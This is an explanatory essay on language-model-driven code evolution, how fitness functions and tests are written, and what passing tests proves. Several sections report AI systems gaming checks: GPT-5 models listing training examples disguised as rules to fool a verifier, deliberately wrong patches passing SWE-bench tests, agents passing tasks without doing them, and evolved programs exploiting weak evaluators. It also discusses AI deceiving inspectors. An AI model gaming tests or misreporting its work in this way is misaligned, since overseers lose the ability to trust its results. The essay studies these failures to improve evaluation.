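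Five tasks are too few to represent everything people want to evolve, and the result depends on the model. The team repeated the two geometry problems with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and got much the same pattern, with evolution ahead by 17 to 26% on Heilbronn and 1 to 7% on circle packing when both methods used equal tokens. But when they repeated the three computer-system tasks with Google's gemini-2.5-flash, evolution's lead grew to 53 to 59% on Cloudcast, 15 to 25% on transaction scheduling and 6 to 15% on PRISM. The average was 30%, or 31% if programs are counted instead of tokens.

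These results make it hard to say that evolution isn't worthwhile on Cloudcast. When a model's fresh attempts score well below the best possible, editing has more room to improve them, provided the model can edit well. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that a model's general ability is distinct from its skill at improving candidates inside a search, so a benchmark score isn't enough to tell in advance whether a model can edit well. All three models in the comparison are small and cheap, and the leads may be different for the strongest models.

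### Experiments in favour of evolution

Developers of evolutionary systems have run their own tests, called ablations, in which they remove one component and measure how much worse the system does. Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time. The full system did better on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In their matrix multiplication example, AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations to arrive at the changes shown. A system that always went back to the starting program would have had to make all those changes in one attempt.

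Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system from Sakana AI that needed only 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing. They compared three rules for choosing which program to edit. Always editing the starting program worked worst. Always editing the best program so far gave quick gains that soon levelled off. With their own rule, which favours both high-scoring programs and those with few offspring, scores kept improving throughout the run. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a similar result for packing 32 circles, where its full system passed AlphaEvolve's score but a simpler evolutionary method and repeated prompting with the starting program did not.

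These ablations are good evidence that a system gets more from each proposal when it builds on earlier ones. They are weaker evidence that it gets more for the same money, since a proposal with more context costs more. But token cost hardly matters when testing one candidate takes 100 hours of computing, as it can with AlphaEvolve. In that case, a method that needs 1,430 evaluations is far cheaper than one that needs 8,000. The five tasks that Oved and colleagues chose don't show this advantage of evolution at its best.

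Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method a budget of $20 on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Google's Gemini 2.5 models throughout. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second simple method matched or beat it on six. This method generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch.

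On the Heilbronn problem, methods that built on earlier programs again scored higher. Independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and the batch method 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. The batch method doesn't use scores to choose which programs to show the model, so showing it earlier attempts may have helped more on this problem than selecting the best ones. This is a guess based on one problem, and Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

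They also found that gains from hints in the prompt can be mistaken for gains from the search. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on circle packing, but in one of three runs without that advice.

Changing the evaluator mattered even more. One of the nine problems is to lower a bound in an inequality from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation, which people had to devise, improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching under the old one had.

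### How elaborate the evolution has to be

Even if building on earlier programs helps, a system may not need the archives, separate populations and selection rules that designers have added. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, removed nearly all of them. Their method prompts a language model for 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, runs them all, and replaces the program with the best edit if that edit scores at least as well. This is evolution in its simplest form, much like the one-parent algorithm for bit strings but with a language model making the changes, although they present it as an alternative to evolution.

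Hill sampling clearly beat repeated edits to the original program on circle packing. In 14 rounds of 512 edits, which took under five hours on eight processors, a small open model found a packing slightly better than AlphaEvolve's. Hill sampling also did best on a problem of Paul Erdős about how little a function can overlap with shifted versions of its complement. The methods tied on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers. Beck and colleagues gave each method the same number of model responses, not the same number of tokens. This should distort the comparison less than it does with a full archive, because both prompts contain just one program.

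They then put the removed parts back, one at a time, on the Erdős problem: editing several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, running 64 separate populations, and showing the model what its program had printed. None gave a significant advantage, and most lowered the score. Evolving the language model's own weights raised the average score of the programs but produced a worse best program than ordinary repeated sampling did.

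This seems to conflict with ShinkaEvolve's ablation, in which always editing the best program soon stopped producing gains. The number of samples may explain the difference. ShinkaEvolve is designed to work with about 150 samples, while hill sampling made 7,168 attempts for its best packing. With 512 attempts per round, hill sampling can find a rare edit that improves the program even when most edits don't.

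Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested the added parts on a larger scale. A harness here is the set of rules for choosing which earlier program the model edits next. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 pairs of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million language model responses. Their baseline was the same greedy editing of the best program, which they repeated 30 or 100 times per pair to measure how much its results varied by chance. They didn't test whether editing beats independent sampling.

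The most promising harness edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. Its estimated chance of beating the baseline on a majority of the 12 pairs was 91%. But with 30 harnesses in the test, at least one was likely to do well by luck, and the result was no longer significant after a correction for this. The estimate for the full OpenEvolve design was only 3%. Some harnesses did help on particular pairs, especially on the Heilbronn problem.

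Gupta and colleagues got better results by choosing the harness during the search. They started 12 runs with different harnesses and kept five after a quarter of the search, two at the halfway point and one after three-quarters. This averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of greedy editing, which use the same total amount of search. Dropping runs early works because a run's score at the halfway point predicts its final score fairly well.

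### Which tasks reward editing

Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn result by saying that editing a good program keeps raising the score over many steps, while on the other four tasks a program written from scratch does almost as well. This fits the earlier example of ten parts that all have to go right, where evolution can keep the finished parts if the score credits each one.

The Heilbronn score probably behaves this way because it depends on many triangles. Eleven points form 165 triangles, and moving a point to enlarge the smallest triangle may shrink several others. A first program can easily produce a legal arrangement, but finding a very good arrangement takes sensible starting positions, a careful method of adjusting them and a way to continue when small adjustments stop helping. Each of these can raise the score a little by itself, so the search can keep one improvement and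 work on the next.

ShinkaEvolve's run on circle packing shows this kind of accumulation. Its final program places the circles in a spiral, adjusts them with two different optimization methods, and shifts single circles or whole rings when it gets stuck. But a capable model can sometimes write most of such a program in one attempt. Gideoni and colleagues got 2.632 on circle packing from independent samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.15% below ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598. The number of improvements evolution has to accumulate therefore depends partly on how good the model's first attempt is.

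Editing also doesn't help when every edit stays close to a bad starting point. That may be why the methods tied in the experiment with sets of whole numbers. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, but the best known sets are spread thinly over a range that can run into the millions. All the methods got stuck at around 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting program, mentioned in the prompt that good sets are sparse and switched to another model, hill sampling reached 99%.

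## Specifying an AI system or evolving it: the arguments on each side

Circle packing and transaction scheduling are narrow problems, and whoever poses one can define a good answer in a few lines of code. Some researchers would use variation and selection to build far more general AI systems, even ones as capable as people. Others would design such systems, or specify what they must do, and consider evolving them wasteful and unsafe.

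### The case for evolving

One argument for evolving a system is that writing a mind by hand would take too long. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of code a day as he did, might need fifty years to program a computer to pass for a person in conversation, even if they never threw any work away. He proposed instead writing a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it. He didn't expect the first child program to be a good one, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The experimenter has to recognise a good learner but doesn't have to know beforehand what makes one.

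Turing expected this to be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. AlphaEvolve's language model does something similar when it reads a program and its scores before proposing an edit. Turing also noticed that a score carries little information. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil gets, and a child who had to discover the words of a poem this way would be punished many times. He therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in a language as well. Putting failed test cases in a prompt along with the score serves the same purpose.

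Nearly seventy years later, Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) made a similar complaint about machine learning. Clune lists dozens of hand-designed components that an intelligent machine might need, such as types of memory and methods of planning. Somebody would eventually have to combine them, but the ambitious combinations he cites join only about six to thirteen. He would rather build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns the network's structure, its learning method and its training environments.

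Clune cites the history of computer vision as evidence. For years researchers wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook these detectors. He also cites natural evolution, a simple process that produced a mind without any understanding of minds. He concludes that learning as much as possible is the only approach "that we are certain can work".

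But Clune doesn't think a score for intelligence would be enough. Selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would fail because they would all score zero, leaving no differences to select on. A score can also lead away from its goal. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for devices that heated food slightly faster would not have produced it. Clune therefore wants the system to invent its own training environments, each with its own reward function. The system would still need a fitness function to decide which environments to keep, and he calls the choice of that function one of the key research questions.

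He also objects to calling his proposal evolutionary, because gradient methods could do the search. Developments since 2019 support his faith in learning more than they support evolution. Large language models acquired most of their abilities through gradient descent on human text, using architectures that people designed.

### How much nature's success proves

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments that start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The first is that the problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it, so engineers will find some way to solve it too. The second, which is the only one that supports evolving AI systems, is that engineers could get the same result by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers.

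They estimated the computing speed needed to replay a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10^25, ten times their estimate for insects, to allow for all other animals. A very simple simulated neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so the replay would need 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3, or 10^37 operations per second. Allowing for cruder and finer simulations, their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do 10^16. At the rate of progress they cite, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, another century would add about 15 orders of magnitude and just reach the bottom of the range.

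Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of that work. Much of natural selection had little to do with intelligence, such as arms races between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that are always lethal kept recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The reduction depends partly on the fitness function, since scoring candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. Scoring an artificial brain might mean simulating how it develops and learns. A short test would take much less computation, but somebody would have to know which short test predicts intelligence.

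It's also possible that evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligent beings evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, those beings will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories in which more observers like them exist, which makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily.

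Without that rule, Shulman and Bostrom need other evidence, so they look at clever animals outside the human line. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. These cases rule out some ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but they don't show how hard it is to get from a crow's abilities to a person's.

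### The case for designing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first objection to evolution, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), is that it is wasteful, because it amounts to designing and testing with no intelligence in the design step. Suppose an AI trying to improve itself has 1,000 units of computing, and testing a change takes 10. It could use 990 units to think of a single change, 90 on each of ten changes, or 10 on each of fifty, or it could test a hundred changes without thinking about any of them. The larger the thing being tested, the more computing each test takes, and the more useful it is to think before testing. Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine a mature AI using directed evolution for anything bigger than a sorting routine.

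His later essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives figures for biology. If a gene raises the average number of offspring by a fraction s, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. For a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, and the gene has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. A human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. One commenter replied that a slow method can still be worthwhile if each test uses few enough resources. These figures also apply poorly to evolution on computers, because a program can fill the whole next generation with copies of the best candidate.

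Language models have further weakened this objection by adding intelligence to the design step. AlphaEvolve can rewrite several hundred lines of code, far more than a sorting routine contains, but its changes are informed, as Yudkowsky recommended. The token comparison by Oved and colleagues only partly answers how to divide a budget between thinking about designs and trying them.

Another objection is that nobody understands what evolution produces. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Clune concedes that building an AI system piece by piece is probably safer, because its makers would know more about what each piece does. He adds that neural networks are already so hard to understand that evolving them might not make matters much worse. The objection is therefore weaker when the alternative to evolution is also hard to understand.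 It also has little force against FunSearch, whose evolved functions were 10 to 20 lines of Python that a mathematician could read.

The most serious objection is that selection satisfies the criterion somebody wrote down and ignores whatever else they wanted. Yudkowsky imagines copying an AI system many times, making random changes and keeping the copies that play the best chess. Abilities that don't help with chess would disappear whenever losing them made the system more efficient, and so would any goals other than winning. He doubts that any self-contained test could be as varied as the real world.

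*Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes how farmers met this problem when they bred from the hens that laid the most eggs. They wanted more eggs from the whole flock but selected hens by their individual output. Farms keep many hens together, and the hen that lays the most may be the one that bullies the others away from the food. Breeding from her produces aggressive hens, which can lower the flock's total.

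Lehman (2019) writes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that nobody has a procedure for writing a complete fitness function. A robot crossing an office may knock over a vase, and a score based only on reaching its destination would not penalize this. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the office that matters. Lehman observes that researchers usually avoid such problems by testing robots in nearly empty simulated rooms.

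Lehman doesn't conclude that people should give up evolution. The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning, and he suggests using evolution to find situations in which AI systems fail. Yudkowsky is much more hostile to evolution in *Creating Friendly AI*, which has a passage headed "Evolution is Not Safe". Even so, he allows that a project would probably turn out all right if it evolved only components, protected the system's goals from mutation and tested for good behaviour throughout.

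*The Selfish Machine* addresses a different fear, that selection would give AI systems drives for survival and dominance like those of wild animals. It argues that the more people with foresight direct the selection, the less it resembles Darwinian evolution and the more it resembles domestication, in which breeders can choose docile animals. This is a good answer, and Yudkowsky's chess example partly supports it, since selection for chess ability wouldn't produce an instinct for survival. But it doesn't address the case of the hens, which were already domesticated.

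### The dilemma

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls the task of getting an AI system to pursue its makers' goals the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists several of his candidate solutions, including coding the values by hand and selecting for them through evolution. Bostrom objects to selection because a search may find a system that meets the formal criterion but not the expectations behind it. A criterion that captured all of those expectations would avoid this, but writing one raises the value-loading problem again.

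*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* reaches a similar conclusion about choosing between possible futures. It describes a malicious AI that designs a world to meet its inspectors' criteria but be otherwise as bad as possible. The inspectors are safe only if their criteria are perfect and already include a solution to the problem of value, which is the hard part. The essay adds that a wide enough search could turn up such a world even without a malicious AI.

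One can extend this reasoning to evolved systems in general:

1. A fitness function selects the right system only if it ranks systems correctly on hard cases, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour or where few candidates behave well.
2. Ranking systems correctly on those cases requires correct judgement about them.
3. Anyone who has that judgement could use it to build the system directly, or to steer it while it runs.
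4. So evolution is dispensable for people who have the judgement and misdirected for people who lack it.

Premise 1 is too strong. In the sorting example, a program that goes through a list three times and one that continues until nothing is out of order both score 5 on the five short lists. A language model would probably propose the second, correct program because it is a standard method. The search can therefore find a correct program even when the score doesn't test the hard cases, because of how the candidates are proposed, but the designer can't tell from the score that it has. A partly accurate score can also be worth using, as Google found with its data centre simulator.

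Premise 2 is true if judgement includes measurement. Engineers can use a wind tunnel to find out how an unusual wing behaves in a crosswind without knowing in advance, but someone has to think of testing it in a crosswind.

People can also have the right judgement and fail to write it down. AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Any programmer could have seen that this was wrong, but the evaluator gave it a high score because nobody had written a check that counted the transactions. Knowing that every transaction must run did not make it obvious how to schedule them quickly, and with the cheating programs removed, evolution still did slightly better than sampling. The conclusion in 4 leaves out cases like this one, where evolution is misdirected at first and useful afterwards.

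Premise 3 fails more often than the others. It fails whenever judging an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a computer can instantly check, without error, whether three Latin squares of order 10 are mutually orthogonal, but nobody has found three that are.

The argument that a good enough score makes evolving unnecessary also fails when the score takes too long to produce at run time. Suppose an inspector needs ten minutes to judge how well a cleaning robot has cleaned a room. Scoring 2,000 candidate control programs would take her about 333 hours, which a company might pay for once. But a robot that used her judgement to choose among five movements ten times a second would need fifty verdicts a second. With evolution, the robot needs her judgement only before it goes on sale.

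In other cases people can judge only the outcome. Cockerels lay no eggs, so a farmer who wants to breed from the best one has to wait and count the eggs each one's daughters lay. He can use the count to choose a cockerel, but not to work out which genes to change. Similarly, the inspector can see that the carpet is still dirty without knowing which of the robot's thousands of movements were at fault.

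The dilemma is strongest where judging an answer is as hard as producing one. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a pension reform whose effects will take twenty years to appear. Nobody can reliably score that advice this year, so a search would favour advisers whose recommendations impress the graders.

But a person who designed the adviser by hand would lack the same judgement. Turing thought it impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality. His example was a driver who has learned to stop at a red light and go at a green one, and then sees both together. Yudkowsky's alternative is a system that works out what its programmers meant, so that they don't have to foresee every case. In 2001 this was only a design on paper, and somebody would still have to judge whether the system had understood them correctly. A search cannot supply judgement that nobody has, so that part of the dilemma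 holds, but it gives no reason to prefer design.

### Where a score can come from

In practice, a designer can put what she knows into a score in several ways, and each requires a different kind of knowledge. The dilemma is therefore too simple, because it assumes that she either has judgement or lacks it.

| Source of the score | What people need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by hand | How to measure success, and what to forbid | It leaves out whatever nobody thought of |
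| People choosing directly | Which candidate is better when they see it | They get tired, and they miss what is hidden |
| A model trained on people's choices | The same, for a sample of candidates | It has to guess about unfamiliar candidates |
| A language model with a rubric | How to describe a good result in words | It can misread the rubric or the candidate |

Most of the systems in the preceding sections score candidates with code, which takes little compute to run and gives the same answer every time. However, the person writing the code has to turn everything she cares about into something a program can check. Lehman explains that people usually do this by trial and error. They write an intuitive fitness function, see a result they didn't want, patch the function and run the search again, sometimes only to find a new problem. This wastes time in a simulation, but a bad early version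 on a real robot around people could hurt somebody.

People can also choose the parents of each generation themselves, which is called interactive evolution. This method is the closest to Turing's experimenter, because the people choosing don't have to explain their choices or even know the reasons for them. But breeding is monotonous, and Lehman describes user fatigue as the main obstacle to doing it on a larger scale. As remedies, he mentions spreading the work over many people and training a model to predict their choices.

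A common way to train such a model starts by showing people pairs of results and asking which they prefer. The model gives each result a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's answers. If two results have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Once trained, the model can score millions of candidates that no person has seen. People only need to recognise the better of two results, but the model will also learn their mistakes. If they prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the model will give confident answers higher scores.

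A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language that a language model applies to each candidate. It suits qualities that people can describe but can't easily test for in code, such as whether a program from AlphaEvolve is simple, or whether an answer to one of the problems that Wang and colleagues collected is a real formula.

Writing a rubric takes less programming skill than writing an evaluator, and the writer can leave some details to the grader's common sense. Because nobody has to write that knowledge down, the dilemma is less severe than it was when every criterion had to be code. But she has to trust that the grader applies terms like "simple" or "a real formula" as she would, and she can check this only by comparing its grades with her own on some of the candidates.

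These methods work well together. Code can quickly reject invalid candidates, a model can grade the rest, and people can examine a few closely. Lehman discusses this division of work as scalable oversight, which means combining quick scores with slow, accurate ones. He uses the example of a cleaning robot. Suppose a glance at a room takes 10 seconds and a proper test of the carpet takes 30 minutes. For 10,000 candidates, the glances would take about 28 hours and the carpet tests 5,000 hours. Testing only the 50 candidates that scored best at a glance would take 25 hours, but a robot that sweeps dirt under the rug also scores very well at a glance, so all 50 might have learned to do it. The carpet tests would expose them but wouldn't show which of the other 9,950 robots had cleaned properly.

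Some of the resource-intensive tests should therefore go to candidates outside the top 50, early enough for the results to correct the easily computed score during the search. Lehman points to methods that use a model to select candidates for testing, for instance those for which its predictions are least certain.

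## What passing the tests shows about an evolved solution

A score covers only the cases somebody ran, whether code, people or a model supplies it. The program that goes through a list three times sorted all five of the designer's lists but fails on 5 4 3 2 1. She could have run more tests, but she would need to know how many are enough and which cases to choose.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

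Suppose a candidate fails on a fraction p of the cases it will meet in use, and a tester draws n cases at random from the same source. The candidate passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A candidate with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests if n is 300, while at a 5% failure rate the chance is about one in five million.

If p were above 1%, 300 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees them can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%. For other numbers of tests, the limit is roughly 3/n. Five passes show very little, since even with randomly chosen lists they would only show, with the same confidence, that p is at most 45%.

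A solution with a low failure rate can still have a serious problem. A hard case that comes up once in 10,000 uses has only a 3% chance of appearing among 300 tests. A tester needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including it. Missing that case may not matter for a photo filter, but it matters a lot for a car's brakes.

### What selection does to the limit

The calculation assumes that the tester settled on one candidate before drawing the tests. An evolutionary search has thousands of candidates and keeps some because they passed. If 10,000 candidates each fail on 1% of cases, about 490 will pass all 300 tests by luck.

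A simple correction works if all 10,000 candidates are fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. So the chance that at least one candidate with a failure rate above p passes every test is at most 10,000 × (1 − p)^300. Since (1 − p)^300 is never more than e^(−300p), setting 10,000 × e^(−300p) equal to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of ln(200,000)/300, or about 4.1%. This limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching only 5.6% for a million.

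But an evolutionary search chooses later candidates based on how earlier ones scored on the same tests, so the union bound has to count every candidate the search might have produced under any pattern of scores. If each round reveals only whether the new candidate did better, there are about 2^100 possible candidates after 100 rounds, and the limit rises to 24%. If each round returns the exact number of tests passed, the limit exceeds 100% after about 50 rounds and so guarantees nothing.

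| How the tester arrived at the candidate | Limit on its failure rate after 300 passes |
|---|---|
| Chose it before drawing the tests | 1.0% |
| Picked it from 10 finalists | 1.8% |
| Picked it from 10,000 candidates fixed in advance | 4.1% |
| Searched for 100 rounds, learning only "better" or "not better" | 24% |
| Searched for 100 rounds, learning the exact score | None |

These are worst-case limits, and an evolved program may be far better than its limit, especially if a language model proposed a standard method. The worst case can still occur when the prompt includes failed test cases, because a candidate can then store the right answers in a table, pass all 300 tests and fail on everything else.

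A held-out test solves this problem. If the designer draws 300 new cases after the search has finished and the winner passes them all, the limit is 1% again. Using the same cases to choose among ten finalists weakens the test only a little. If she resumes the search after each failure and reuses the cases, they gradually become part of the fitness function.

A held-out test doesn't help if its cases differ from the ones the program will handle in use. The three-pass program sorts every list of up to four numbers, so it would pass a million random tests of that length. It fails on 20% of the orders of five different numbers and on 97% of the orders of ten. The inputs to security software aren't random, because an attacker looks for one that makes the program fail.

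### When one failure is too many

For some purposes even a very low failure rate is too high. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied AI systems that rewrite their own code, where one bad change could corrupt the system's goals. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post announcing their paper, argues that statistical tests, such as an evolutionary algorithm's average score on test problems, don't suit these changes because the risk of catastrophe should not add up from one change to the next. The post suggests something like mathematical proof, which is as strong as its axioms however many steps it has.

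A reader replied in the comments that statistical methods can give guarantees nearly as strong as proofs, such as a chance of failure of at most 10^−100. A defender of the paper answered that this would take 10^100 tests in a generic problem, and that the test cases would have to match real use to 100 decimal places. The reader countered that far fewer trials are enough to estimate the difference between two averages to within 0.01 with that much confidence.

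The two were talking about different quantities. The reader's 10^−100 is the chance that the tester's conclusion is wrong, while the defender's is the chance that the system fails. The first is easy to make small and the second is very hard, as these numbers show:

| What the tester wants to establish | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence | 300 |
| Failure rate below 1%, with a 10^−100 chance of being wrong | 23,000 |
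| Difference between two average scores to within 0.01, with a 10^−100 chance of being wrong | 4.6 million |
| Failure rate below 10^−11, with 95% confidence | 300 billion |
| Failure rate below 10^−100, with 95% confidence | 3 × 10^100 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to the paper's worry. The discussion mentions a billion changes in a row, and keeping the total risk to 1% would require a failure rate of about 10^−11 for each. That would take 300 billion tests per change, which is far fewer than 10^100 but still too many for anything slow to test. Another reader pointed out that the risks could shrink instead, from 1% for the first change to 0.1% for the second and so on, for a total of just over 1%. That would still require a reason to believe that each change was ten times safer than the one before.

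The reader's better argument was that anyone who knows enough about a system's structure to prove strong statements about it should also be able to use that structure in statistics. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that wants to estimate how often AI systems give catastrophic outputs, has since pursued this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, and multiplying the three estimates gives the probability of the catastrophe, 10^−18.

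Fewer samples are needed because the conditions are known to be independent. If they always occur together, the true risk is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and three million samples used only to measure each condition by itself wouldn't reveal this. The paper's defender said he would accept a tiny failure rate from any statistical method whose assumptions were true, but expected the assumptions to be the difficulty. Structural knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but the tester has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

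### Programs that pass without solving the task

Early work on automated program repair showed that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and two colleagues introduced in 2009, evolved repairs for faulty programs. A candidate's fitness depended on the tests it passed, including at least one that exposed the bug. By 2012 its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Zichao Qi, Martin Rinard and two colleagues re-examined those repairs in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the 55 bugs. Many of the others didn't produce the right output on the test inputs, but passed because the test scripts checked something weaker, such as whether the program exited normally. Most of those that did produce the right output amounted to deleting a feature. Deleting code that crashes can pass the tests because it stops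 the crash, and no test checked that the feature still worked.

Language models have found an even simpler way to pass. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker applied each answer to the same trains. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check but is useless for any new train. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule about particular numbered cars.

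To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars without changing their colours or other properties. This breaks a solution that only lists names, while a real rule still works. The formula for 300 passes would not have helped here, because the models had seen every test case, with its answer, before they replied.

The models that produced lists were the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason raised its count from 0 to 32 and then 84. Of the 498 lists, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. These model families differ in many ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy whose checker accepted lists increasingly produced them, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains did not. These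 results all come from one kind of puzzle, so they don't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

Tests of ordinary software can be just as easy to satisfy. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue description and the project's code, and has to write a patch that passes tests the model hasn't seen. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 of these problems. For 14 of them (29%), at least one wrong patch passed. In R2E-Gym, a collection used for training, a single attempt produced a wrong patch that passed on 4 of 16 tasks.

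The samples are small, and the 14 problems come from only two projects. Rajan also asked whether models benefit from weak tests without trying to cheat. Across 134 sets of published results, models solved 14 percentage points more of the problems with weak tests than of the others, after an adjustment for difficulty. I would not put much weight on this figure, because every model faced the same 49 problems. If the 14 problems with weak tests are easier in a way the difficulty ratings missed, nearly all the models will show the same gap.

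Other audits have found similar weaknesses. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, are wrong. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,968 tasks for AI agents that work in a command-line terminal. Given only the task descriptions, leading models could pass 323 of these without doing the task.

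### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole set. The other 362 problems weren't audited, so their error rate is unknown.

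The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a specific implementation detail. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a patch that fixes the issue with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a function for solving equations, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

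Passing a nearly impossible test can be a sign that a model saw part of the solution during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with the software version that introduced it, and had apparently learned both from the project's release notes in its training data.

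OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That share isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate because it includes other defects, such as instructions that give away part of the solution.

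The two kinds of error can cancel out in an average. For *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, researchers corrected the tests and task descriptions and then regraded 1,890 existing programs. The corrections changed 170 grades, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the total number of passes rose by only four. Both kinds of error would still have harmed an evolutionary search, because it keeps or drops each candidate by its own grade.

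False rejections can also make a problem look too hard. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks from SWE-Gym, another training collection. Among the tasks that the model never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A designer whose search makes no progress should therefore check the tests before concluding that the search is at fault.

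### More tests and better-chosen ones

Adding tests to a weak set helps catch common failures, but the larger set can still miss rare ones. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, generated extra inputs automatically and used reference solutions to find the right answers. It expanded the tests in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, from an average of 3.1 per task to 105.4. A program that fails on 10% of cases has a 73% chance of passing three random tests, but only about one chance in 60,000 of passing 105. Even 105 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including a hard case that comes up once in 10,000 uses.

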